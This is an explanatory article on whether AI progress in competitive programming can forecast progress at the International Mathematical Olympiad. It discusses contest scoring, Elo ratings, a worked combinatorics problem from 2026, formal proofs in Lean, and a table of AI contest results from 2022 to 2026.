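# Extrapolating AI progress from competitive programming to olympiad mathematics

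## The contests, their scores and what an extrapolation assumes

In competitive programming and olympiad mathematics, people solve short, self-contained problems under a time limit, and AI researchers use both kinds of contest to measure how well their systems reason. In February 2022, DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which wrote programs at about the level of an average contestant. No AI system had by then earned enough points for even a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A forecaster could therefore try to use the programming result to estimate how soon a machine would solve an olympiad combinatorics problem. A member of an olympiad jury reasoned this way that year in a comment on Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a post in which Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recorded his disagreement with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about when a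 machine would win gold.

An inference of this kind is an extrapolation between domains. The source domain is the field where progress has been measured, here programming contests. The target domain is the field being forecast, here olympiad mathematics and above all its combinatorics. The extrapolation relies on a mapping, an assumed relation that turns a score in the source domain into an expected score in the target domain. AI systems had reached full marks at the IMO by 2026, so such forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

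### Programming contests

In a programming contest, each problem describes an input and the output required for it, and the contestant writes a program to produce that output. An automatic judge runs the program on a set of tests, most of them hidden from the contestant, and accepts it only if every output is correct and produced within fixed limits on time and memory. A correct method therefore fails if it is too slow on large inputs. The judge doesn't check why a program works, so a contestant can submit a method without being able to prove it correct.

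After a rejection, a contestant can usually submit again, with a penalty that depends on the contest. Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, ranks people by the problems they solve and by a penalty that grows with the minutes they take and the wrong submissions they make before a correct one, according to *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, has more lenient rules. Contestants have ten hours in all for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, and only their best result on each part of a problem counts, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025). In 2024 the maximum score was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360. University teams compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

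Being allowed to resubmit helps an AI system more than it helps a person. AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then picked ten to submit. Much of this selection can be automated, because a program that fails the sample tests in the problem statement is wrong.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

More than 100 countries send teams of up to six school pupils to the IMO. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days to solve three problems, using only writing and drawing instruments. They hand in proofs, which team leaders and independent coordinators assess against a marking scheme under the IMO's *Regulations*. The two sides agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem, for a maximum of 42. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in a preview of the 2025 contest that a correct answer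 without a proof earns at most one point, even on problems that ask for a number or a formula. Problems 1 and 4 are normally the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest.

About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so gold goes to about the top 8%. The Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, chooses the medal boundaries only once it knows the distribution of scores. Since 2015 it has voted on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing which scores the options correspond to. Myers (2026) describes this procedure in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* and counts 55 golds among the 666 contestants in 2026.

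The gold boundary ranged from 24 to 34 points in the ten years before 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*. Four complete solutions (28 points) were enough in 2015, 2017 and 2021. The boundary was 29 in 2016 and 2024, and between 31 and 34 in the other five years, which in practice meant a fifth solution or a large part of one. It rose to 35, or five complete solutions, in 2025 and fell to 29 in 2026. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a pupil who took gold with four perfect solutions, one point on problem 6 and nothing on problem 3.

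A gold medal is an awkward target for a forecaster because the cutoff depends on how that year's contestants did, and they may struggle with problems that are easy for a machine. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. A forecast about a kind of problem, such as hard combinatorics, avoids the shifting cutoff but requires a definition of "hard".

### Subjects and difficulty

IMO problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Olympiad combinatorics covers counting, arrangements, games, processes and extremal configurations. Its problems require little theory but usually need a new idea. In problem 4 of the 2018 IMO, two players take turns putting stones on a grid of 20 by 20 points. One of them may never have two of her own stones at distance √5, and the task is to find how many stones she can be sure of placing, which is 100. The rules are simple,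 but no textbook theorem solves the problem, so the contestant has to invent a strategy for each player and prove that both work.

The usual measure of difficulty is the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), by the American olympiad coach Evan Chen (2025). It rates problems in steps of 5, where 5 is "very easy" by IMO standards, 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The scale formally runs to 60, but the top two steps are for problems unfit for a timed exam. Chen assumes a well-trained student and counts fiddly details towards difficulty, so a long routine calculation can earn a high rating.

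His chart covers all 150 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 and labels 39 of them as combinatorics. Of those 39, 21 are rated 35 or higher, compared with 30 of the 111 problems in the other three subjects, so a combinatorics problem is about twice as likely to be hard. But 11 of the 39 are rated 15 or lower, so a forecast about "an olympiad combinatorics problem" is hard to evaluate unless it includes a difficulty level.

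Chen insists that the ratings are personal opinion, but the contest statistics are an imperfect substitute. Problems 2 and 3 of 2017 both have a MOHS rating of 40, yet contestants averaged 2.304 points on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen attributes the gap to generous marking on problem 2 and to the time contestants spent on it, which left them too little for problem 3. Several of his students solved problem 3 when given it by itself. *MOHS was a mistake* (Chen, 2024) later complained that the scale set off endless quarrels among students whose pride was at stake, and advised advanced students to stop using it. Chen still accepted the scale as a rough filter for finding hard problems, and a forecaster needs little more than that. A 25-point difference in rating between two problems means a lot, although a 5-point difference probably means nothing.

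### The Elo formula

Programming has a more formal scale. Codeforces gives its contestants ratings of the Elo type, a system first built for chess, and places its problems on the same scale. If R is the solver's rating and D the rating of the problem, the probability of a solution during a contest is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

When R and D are equal, P is one half. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, explained problem ratings this way when he introduced them, and added that a solver rated 200 points above a problem has a chance of about 0.75 and one rated 400 points above it about 0.9. For a solver rated 2700 and a problem rated 3000, the exponent is 300/400 = 0.75, ten to that power is about 5.62, and P is 1/6.62, or about 15%. Each further 400 points of difficulty divides the odds by ten. The solver would need a rating of 3000 for an even chance on the same problem and about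 3380 for a 90% chance.

The formula also shows how modest AlphaCode's "average contestant" level is. The median Codeforces rating in November 2024 was roughly 1,090, based on the percentiles in *CodeElo* (2025). A contestant with that rating has about one chance in 3,000 of solving a problem rated 2,500.

The two common ways to give a machine a rating measure slightly different things. One is to record which problems it solves and find the R that best fits the formula, as in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test that takes problems from programming contests. The other is to insert the machine into the ranking of a real contest and calculate the rating that would be expected to produce that rank. Because speed counts towards rank, a machine that answers within a minute can finish among people rated 2700 without having an even chance of solving problems rated 2700.

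The D in the formula is also imperfect, because it reflects what people did in the contest, including which problems they never got round to reading. In a comment under Mirzayanov's announcement, one user argued that a problem rated 2500 deserved 1500, and that its rating was high because the statement was long and almost nobody had bothered with it. A long statement is not much of an obstacle for a machine, so a rating like this can overstate how hard the problem is for one.

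### Reasoning models

Most of the results after AlphaCode come from reasoning models. A reasoning model is a large language model, a system that produces text piece by piece, that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose solution a computer can check, and the computer gives each attempt a score, which is the reward. It scores a program by running tests and a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known one. Training then adjusts the model so that the kind of reasoning that led to high scores becomes more likely. OpenAI credits this training with teaching its models to catch errors, break a task into parts and change approach when stuck. Its o3 model often wrote a slow brute-force program to check a faster one, a habit that nobody had built in by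 hand. The method suits programming and short-answer mathematics equally well, but it is harder to apply to proofs, because a computer can't use a simple comparison to tell whether an argument in ordinary prose is sound. Epoch AI gave this in mid-2025 as a reason why language models were weaker at the IMO's kind of problem.

### What an extrapolation assumes

AkshajK's *MathForces* (2024), which announced the rating system of the olympiad practice site MathDash, rates the six problems of a recent IMO at about 2100, 2500, 3000, 2100, 2500 and 3000 on the site's own scale. A forecaster could treat these as Codeforces ratings. A machine rated 2700 would then have a 97% chance of solving each of problems 1 and 4, 76% for each of problems 2 and 5, and 15% for each of problems 3 and 6. Its expected total would be about 3.8 problems, or 26 points if every attempt earns seven or nothing. A score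 of 26 won gold in 2015, silver in 2016 and bronze in 2022.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the supposition that the two rating scales match. MathDash and Codeforces rate different people at different tasks, so 2700 on one may not correspond to 2700 on the other. If IMO problems belong 300 rating points higher on the Codeforces scale, the same machine's expected IMO score is about 17 points.

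More elaborate forecasts have the same structure. Let s(t) be the score in the source domain at time t, and let f map that score to the target domain. The forecast is the first date at which f(s(t)) reaches the target. That date is right only if three conditions hold.

1. The forecaster has measured the source trend correctly, and it continues.
2. The mapping is stable: a given score in programming goes with the same expected score in mathematics next year as it does today.
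3. The target problems resemble the problems on which the forecaster formed the mapping.

Errors in measured ratings can distort the forecast. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from China, first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for it, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a later report gave the same version 1,530. If ratings are rising by 500 points a year, a discrepancy of that size moves the forecast by a year, even before the extrapolation to mathematics. Repeated tests of the same model show how large such errors are. Contest results over several years, and measurements of how long a task machines can complete, help in judging whether the trend will continue.

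The forecaster derives a mapping between programming and mathematics scores from existing models and applies it to future ones. AlphaCode reached its level by generating many programs and discarding those that failed, a technique with no obvious counterpart for written proofs. A reasoning model at the same programming level might be much better at mathematics, or no better if its developers had trained it on little except code. The evidence here consists of results for the same models in both domains, at one moment and over time. These correlations show that the two scores have moved together so far, but not why. Researchers get closer to the cause by training a model in only one domain and testing whether it improves in the other.

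Human intuition is most likely to mislead in judging how alike the problems are. Christiano observed in 2022 that, among people, solving the hardest IMO problems correlates closely with winning gold, but the relation looked noisy to him for machines. Two years later AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest, an algebra problem that almost no contestant solved, but failed on problem 5, a combinatorics problem that about a third of them solved completely. A mapping based on human difficulty would have predicted the opposite. Evidence about how alike the problems are can come from close analysis of what they require and from separate success rates for each subject.

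Past forecasts test all three assumptions together. If a forecast was wrong, at least one assumption failed, but the error alone doesn't show which. A forecast may also have been right because two errors cancelled, for instance if programming performance improved faster than expected but the mapping overestimated the corresponding performance in mathematics.

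## What programming problems and olympiad combinatorics share, and what a proof adds

One argument for extending a forecast from programming to combinatorics is that people use similar methods in both. Neither field requires much theory. People try small cases, look for a quantity that never changes, test a greedy rule (take whatever looks best at each step) or build the required object piece by piece.

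Two problems from the 2026 IMO show how close olympiad reasoning can be to programming. Problem 1 starts with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. A move takes two numbers that are still greater than 1 and replaces them with their greatest common divisor and their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants had to prove that exactly one number greater than 1 remains at the end, and that it is the same whatever the moves. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, first shows that the process stops, because each move either adds a permanent 1 to the board or makes the product of all the numbers smaller. Programmers use the same kind of argument to prove that a loop terminates. He then follows a single prime through a move. If it divides the two old numbers x and y times, with x ≤ y, it divides the new ones x and y − x times. This is a step of Euclid's algorithm, one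 of the first that programmers learn, and it leaves the greatest common divisor of all such exponents on the board unchanged.

In the game in Problem 4, Mulan repeatedly cuts a paper triangle in two through a corner, and her opponent discards one part. She wins if the remaining triangle ever has an angle of exactly θ. She can force a win only when θ is 180° divided by a whole number of at least 2. For any other θ, Chen shows that the opponent can start with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ and keep such a triangle after every cut. Programmers also solve games by dividing positions into winning and losing ones.

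A former contestant in both kinds of competition wrote in 2024 that people who train for the informatics olympiad tend to find olympiad combinatorics easier, and that an IMO gold medallist had once advised him to read about algorithm design instead of the usual combinatorics books. This evidence is anecdotal, and people who do well in one contest may simply be good at both. It also doesn't show which part of a solution the training helps with. Problem 3 of the same IMO separates those parts well.

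### Sharing a stick

Liu Bang and Xiang Yu have a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most n points on it, then Xiang marks at most n other points, and they cut the stick at every mark. They take turns claiming pieces, Liu first, and each wants as much length as possible. The problem asks for the largest total length that Liu can guarantee for each n. Russia proposed it, according to the IMO (2026).

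Suppose n = 1 and Liu's mark leaves a longer piece of length a and a shorter one of length 1 − a. If a is at most 2/3, Xiang can mark nothing, and Liu gets a. If a is more than 2/3, Xiang can halve the longer piece. Each player then takes one half, and Liu also gets the short piece, so Liu's total is a/2 + (1 − a) = 1 − a/2, which is less than 2/3. So Liu can't be sure of more than 2/3.

Liu can guarantee himself at least 2/3 by choosing a = 2/3. If Xiang cuts the long piece, Liu takes its larger part, Xiang takes the piece of length 1/3, and Liu takes the rest of the long piece. If Xiang cuts the short piece, Liu takes the long piece first.

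The general answer is 2^n/(2^(n+1) − 1), which gives 2/3 for n = 1, 4/7 for n = 2 and 8/15 for n = 3. Liu achieves it by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2^n.

In a programming contest, the same question would have n as the input and the fraction as the output. A contestant could restrict Liu's marks to a grid of N equal steps, allow Xiang a grid twice as fine, and have the computer try every combination. For n = 1, the best guaranteed share never exceeds 2/3 and first reaches it at N = 3. For n = 2, the maximum is 4/7, at N = 7. For n = 3, it is 8/15, at N = 15, where the program has to try only about 1.4 million combinations. The denominators 3, 7 and 15 are each one less than a power of two, and the numerators are 2, 4 and 8. The contestant can then submit one line that prints 2^n/(2^(n+1) − 1), which passes every test because the formula is right, without knowing why it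 is right.

Developers give this recipe to language models as well. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes work on AIMO 3, a contest graded on final answers. It includes a prompt with instructions to compute the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and onwards, look for a pattern, state a conjecture, and then either prove it or "compute the answer directly from the pattern".

### The proof, and a strategy that fails

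At the IMO the formula is where the work begins. A proof must show that Xiang can hold Liu down to this share however Liu marks the stick, and that Liu can reach it however Xiang replies. Chen first gets rid of the claiming phase. Each player does best to take the longest piece left, so if the lengths in descending order are x1, x2, x3 and so on, Liu gets x1 + x3 + x5 + … and his lead over Xiang is

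G = x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 + …

Liu's share is (1 + G)/2, so the formula is equivalent to a lead of 1/(2^(n+1) − 1).

Xiang's half of the proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Liu's marks create at most n + 1 segments. With n + 1 segments, there are 2^(n+1) ways to choose a group of them, counting the empty group, and every group has a total length between 0 and 1. When these totals are listed in order, the 2^(n+1) − 1 gaps between neighboring totals add up to at most 1, so at least one gap is no longer than 1/(2^(n+1) − 1). The two groups on either side of that gap have nearly equal totals, and the difference stays the same when Xiang ignores any segments they share.

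Xiang then imagines the two groups laid side by side and copies the divisions of each onto the other. This gives pairs of equal pieces, except in the overhang, where the longer group extends past the shorter one. He halves every segment outside the two groups and any whole segment in the overhang. Equal pieces cancel in G, leaving only one piece of the overhang, which is no longer than the difference between the groups. The method never needs more than n marks. For example, if Liu divides the stick into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Xiang cuts the 0.5 piece into 0.3 and 0.2, and the players end with equal lengths.

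If the stick is rescaled so that Liu's segments are 1, 2, 4, …, 2^n, its total length is 2^(n+1) − 1. Chen shows by induction that Xiang's first k pieces total at most 2^(n−1) + 2^(n−2) + … + 2^(n−k). At the first k where this bound failed, Xiang's k-th piece would have to be longer than 2^(n−k). All 2k pieces claimed so far would be at least as long as that piece, so they would come from the k largest segments, whose total is 2^n + … + 2^(n−k+1). Each of Xiang's pieces is no longer than the one Liu took just before it, so Xiang would have at most half of this total. That half equals the bound, which contradicts the assumption that he exceeded it. With k = n, Xiang ends up with at most 2^n − 1, and Liu with at least 2^n.

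A second argument in Chen's notes applies to any division of the stick. Draw a point for each of Liu's segments and one extra point for an imaginary segment of length 0. Pair the pieces in order of size and, for each pair, draw a line between the points for the segments they came from. Join the point for the last, unpaired piece's segment to the extra point. There are n + 2 points and only n + 1 lines, so some connected part of the drawing is a tree, with no closed loops. Colour its points in two colours so that every line joins different colours. The difference in total length between the colours is a sum of the differences within pairs, each with a plus or minus sign, so it can't exceed G. The totals of two different groups of distinct powers of two differ by at least 1, so G is at least 1. Competitive programmers routinely use connected components, trees and two-colourings, but here these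 tools help only with the proof, not with finding the formula.

Chen also records a common wrong strategy for Xiang. At each of n steps, Xiang takes the two longest unmatched pieces, a and b, and either halves a or cuts a piece of length b from it. Both options produce a matching pair and reduce the number of unmatched pieces by one. For small n, a good sequence of choices always exists, and it looks plausible that the same holds for every n. With n = 1 and a stick of length 3, the possible leads are b and a − b. They can't both be more than 1, because a would then be more than 2 and the stick longer than 3. A longer case check gives the same result for n = 2 and n = 3.

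The strategy fails on a stick of length 31 divided into segments of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. Chen labels this counterexample n = 5, the number of segments, but n in the problem is the number of marks, which is 4. Xiang needs to keep Liu's lead to at most 1, but the best of the 16 sequences his four choices allow leaves Liu ahead by 1.01. The pigeonhole method does far better on the same stick, because 6.42 + 4.34 + 2.09 = 12.85, which differs from the longest segment by only 0.05.

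Checking the wrong strategy by computer for up to three marks would have revealed no fault, and random tests with four marks could easily miss a failure this narrow. An olympiad grader can refuse credit without a counterexample, because the contestant never proved that a good sequence exists.

### What the two kinds of judge reward

A correct guess is enough to solve the programming version of the stick problem, but the olympiad version requires a proof. Programming scores should therefore predict combinatorics performance better on benchmarks graded by final answer than on those graded by proof.

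The contrast is weaker for hard programming problems. Many have no formula to guess, and the contestant needs an algorithm that is correct and fast. Working out why a method is correct is often the surest way to avoid a rejected submission.

The same difference makes proofs in ordinary language harder to reward in training than programs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two current workarounds, which are to check only the final answer or to compare the steps with a reference proof using systems that nobody can fully trust. On the stick problem, the first method would give a lucky guess full reward. Under the second, the reward would depend on whether the grader noticed that the halving-and-matching strategy lacks a proof. Both rewards are weaker evidence of sound reasoning than passed tests are of a working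 program.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured construction and proof separately on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. A language model graded the proofs against a marking scheme for each problem. For half the problems, the model under test also had to output an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a Python program checked. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, produced valid objects 75% of the time, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on the 50 problems that required only a proof, it scored 43.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4%.

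In the reverse case, a highly graded proof came with no valid object. Zhang and colleagues inspected such cases and often found a gap in the proof, such as a claim that the object exists without enough detail to build it. They lowered the scores of these proofs, which reduced GPT-5.5's score on the construction problems from 72.3% to 68.4%. Some failures may be less serious, since a sound idea in the wrong output format also fails the check.

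Of all the proofs that did not get full marks, 41.2% lacked the central idea and 20.0% proved or optimised the wrong thing. False lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and missing cases together made up 25.5%. So these models, from the first half of 2026, more often lacked an idea than made mistakes in writing the proof. Practice at programming might help them find the idea, because programmers have to do that too. But a language model graded the proofs, and it may disagree with expert human markers.

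### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. AI work most often uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The user states a theorem and then gives commands, called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean builds a complete formal proof from these tactics, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. As *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026) explains, a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a value has its declared type. The kernel accepts a proof only if it covers every case, whereas tests try a program on only some inputs.

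Formal proof checking gives developers the automatic reward that informal proofs lack. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model produced from roughly a million informal problems. It lost one point for every tactic it used before completing a proof, which encouraged short proofs. Hubert and colleagues point out that even a mistranslated problem was useful for training, because the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

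The kernel can't check whether the formal statement captures the original problem, or whether an answer is useful. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an American contest problem that asks for the smallest possible length of a triangle's side. Lean accepts the answer 245 with a proof, but it also accepts an answer that amounts to "the smallest possible length is the smallest possible length". In the stick problem, the equivalent would be to define c as the largest share that Liu can guarantee. Sun and colleagues block such answers by limiting the symbols that an answer may contain.

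Their system follows the programmer's recipe and then attempts a proof. One language model enumerates small cases in Python and conjectures an answer, and a second, specialised in Lean, tries to prove it. If the second model disproves the conjecture, the system returns to enumeration. It solved 17 of 346 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, and 18 of 75 from other competitions. The low scores partly reflect limited computation, since AlphaProof's training used several orders of magnitude more. They also show that much can remain to be done after a system has a way to guess answers.

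Combinatorics is particularly awkward to formalise in Lean. For *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?*, Chang (2025) asked Lean users that question after AlphaProof had failed on both combinatorics problems of the 2024 IMO. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that a number theory problem usually has one natural formal statement, whereas a problem about a creature crossing a board with hidden obstacles requires design decisions, some of which can make the proof much harder. Mathlib, Lean's library of known mathematics, also has theorems about divisors and remainders but may have none that help with the board problem.

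The stick problem has the same difficulty. Stating it in Lean requires deciding how to represent the marks, defining the pieces they create, and describing a strategy as a rule that gives a choice for every position. Chen's shortcut of sorting the pieces would simplify the statement, but it is already a step of the solution and needs a proof. By contrast, Problem 5 of the same IMO asks for all functions that satisfy two inequalities, which can be written in Lean almost word for word.

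David Wärn, another participant in Chang's discussion, thought combinatorics also makes the search for a proof harder. In Problem 6 of 2024, an algebra problem, every intermediate step is an equation or implication in a handful of symbols. Problem 3 of that year, in combinatorics, requires a new definition of "state" under which a sequence moves through only finitely many states. A system has to invent that definition before it can prove anything about it, so it must search over possible definitions as well as possible steps. Joseph Myers added that AlphaProof's format, which packed the whole problem into one statement with no auxiliary definitions, made combinatorics problems harder to state, but he was less sure that it made them harder to solve. Translation alone cannot explain the 2024 failures, because people had translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand.

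Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO illustrates how much work it can take to formalize a proof. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. Seven months after the contest, lean-tom, a Lean beginner, published what he believed was the first complete Lean proof, written with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (lean-tom, 2026) reports a length of about 4,700 lines, which another user soon cut to 3,700. Much of that length may be due to inexperience and to the AI, since Buzzard remarked that AI-written Lean code is typically five or ten times as long as an expert's. On that basis, lean-tom guessed that an expert would need 500 to 800 lines, which is still long for a solution that takes a page or two in prose.

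Automated provers have had mixed results on such material. In a single run described in *VERITAS* (2026), a proof-search system with a small language model proved 17 of 55 combinatorics theorems in Lean. Most of the 17 were textbook exercises, although 26 of the 55 theorems came from olympiads. Stronger systems can prove much more. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists Lean proofs of all 12 problems in that year's Putnam, eight found by the end of the contest and four in the following days. This is the company's own account, but it published the proofs, so others can check them in Lean. A strong enough prover can therefore handle formal statements of combinatorics problems, though the need for them probably held back the systems of 2024.

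### Are there patterns to reuse?

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of that year's six IMO problems, former contestants explained more generally why the other two might have remained unsolved. One said that in geometry, a well-prepared student knows many techniques and familiar configurations, and can often fall back on coordinates and calculation. In combinatorics, the contestant recalled, students had to play with the set-up until they had an insight, and take each serious problem on its own terms. The contestant's example was Problem 2 of the 2011 IMO, about a line that turns like a windmill around a set of points. It needs almost no theory, but the average score was about 1.5 out of 7, half of what the organisers usually aim for.

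Another former contestant argued that if the space of possible solutions has little structure, an AI system can't search it efficiently or learn much from one problem that helps with the next. On this view, practice on thousands of programming problems would help little with a new combinatorics problem, however similar the two fields look.

The first of these contestants conceded that the claim has limits. People do get better at combinatorics with practice, so something must carry over between problems, and trainers have become better at collecting techniques. The stick problem requires both a familiar technique and a new idea. Chen calls its pigeonhole step standard, and a trained student will have seen many like it. But a contestant has to invent the mirrored cuts, which turn two groups of nearly equal length into a strategy for Xiang.

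Others replied that machines may not need the patterns. One commenter described the usual approach to ad hoc problems as working out small cases, spotting a regularity and testing it by brute force, which a computer does faster than any person. But he was willing to bet that AlphaProof would fail on almost any combinatorics problem at the time. Some critics cited the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

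AlphaProof's results are evidence that more computation helps. When Hubert and colleagues extended its search from two minutes to twelve hours of processor time per problem, its success rate on past non-geometry IMO problems rose by more than 10 percentage points. A second technique added another 15 points. For each hard problem, the system generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. This could take hundreds of processor-days per problem, but it gave the system relevant practice for problems unlike any in its training. Even with this technique, AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem at the 2024 IMO, so more computation at that scale was not enough.

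AI systems earned full marks at the 2026 IMO, including on the stick problem. So if olympiad combinatorics lacks reusable patterns, that did not hold AI systems back for long. The scores don't show whether the systems used search to make up for the missing patterns or had learned patterns that human trainers never wrote down.

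## Results in the two kinds of contest, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, AI systems went from average to better than the best human at programming contests, and from no medal to full marks at the IMO. A forecaster can use programming as an early sign of progress in mathematics only if the programming results came first, by a fairly steady margin.

| Date | Field | System | Score | Conditions |
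|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | Programming | AlphaCode (DeepMind) | About the average Codeforces contestant | Up to a million programs per problem, ten submitted |
| Dec 2023 | Programming | AlphaCode 2 (Google DeepMind) | 85th percentile on Codeforces | Same approach |
| Jul 2024 | Mathematics | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28/42 at the IMO, silver | Up to three days; people translated the problems |
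| Sep 2024 | Programming | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 808 on Codeforces | Simulated contests |
| Sep 2024 | Programming | o1-ioi (OpenAI) | 1807 on Codeforces; 213/600 at the IOI, no medal | Codeforces simulated; IOI live, 50 submissions per problem |
| Dec 2024 | Programming | o3 (OpenAI) | 2724 on Codeforces | Simulated contests |
| Feb 2025 | Programming | o3, later version | 395.64/600 on the 2024 IOI, gold level | After the contest, 50 submissions per problem |
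| Jul 2025 | Mathematics | Unreleased OpenAI model; Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 35/42 each at the IMO, gold | Contest hours; OpenAI chose its own graders |
| Aug 2025 | Programming | Group of OpenAI models | Sixth place at the IOI, gold | Contest hours, 50 submissions per problem |
| Sep 2025 | Programming | Group of OpenAI models; Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 12/12 and 10/12 at the ICPC, gold | Contest hours, different test environments |
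| Dec 2025 | Both | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 35/42 on the 2025 IMO; 492/600 on the 2025 IOI | After the contests |
| Mar 2026 | Both | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | 35/42 on the 2025 IMO; 439.28/600 on the 2025 IOI | After the contests |
| Jul 2026 | Programming | OpenAI system | 5/5 at the AtCoder World Tour Finals | Live exhibition match |
| Jul 2026 | Mathematics | Celia (Huawei); dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42/42 each at the IMO | By the companies' account; time limit, after the pupils' exam |
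| Jul 2026 | Mathematics | System based on Nemotron | 30/42 at the IMO, gold | Official grading |
| Aug 2026 | Programming | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (NVIDIA) | 535.4/600 at the IOI, above the best human | During the contest, unofficial and unsupervised |

### Programming

AlphaCode 2 used the same approach as its predecessor and solved nearly twice as many problems. The next gains came from reasoning models, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives their ratings in simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was rated 808, in the 11th percentile. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 1258, and the full version reached 1673.

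OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which entered the 2024 IOI. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks, which are versions with easier limits worth part of the marks. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it generated and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. It then submitted programs from the groups that looked best. It scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile, just short of bronze. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have earned about 156 points, and submitting 10,000 per problem would have earned 362, just above the gold line.

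OpenAI dropped most of this machinery for o3. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. That was enough for a gold-level score on the 2024 problems, in a test run long after the contest.

A year later OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models at the IOI, using another model and a simple rule to choose which answers to submit. Only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). At the ICPC that September, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Google's system solved ten problems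 in 17 submissions, according to a commenter under a Codeforces post by the user jonathanirvings.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan may be the closest of these contests to olympiad mathematics. Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor, described the problems in its algorithm division as requiring a lot of thinking and relatively little coding. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models weren't good enough for that division in 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. One problem took the system about three hours, and another took longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, as saying that his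 team could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

The top human at the 2026 IOI, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 37 points higher. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe a run on up to 760 of the company's processors, and they don't claim that the resources were equal. Five later runs with a simpler procedure averaged 521.72, and the lowest scored 495.0, just below Xu.

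### Mathematics

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold by one point at the 2024 IMO. General-purpose language models were much weaker at proofs. Even in mid-2025, the best of them solved only two of the six problems on that year's USAMO, an American contest similar to the IMO, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

Within weeks, OpenAI and Google both had gold-level scores at the 2025 IMO. Each earned 35 points, according to the journalist Richard Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both systems solved five problems within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the most impressive part of its result. The IMO's president said his organisation could not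 validate the AI methods, according to the newsletter The Sizzle.

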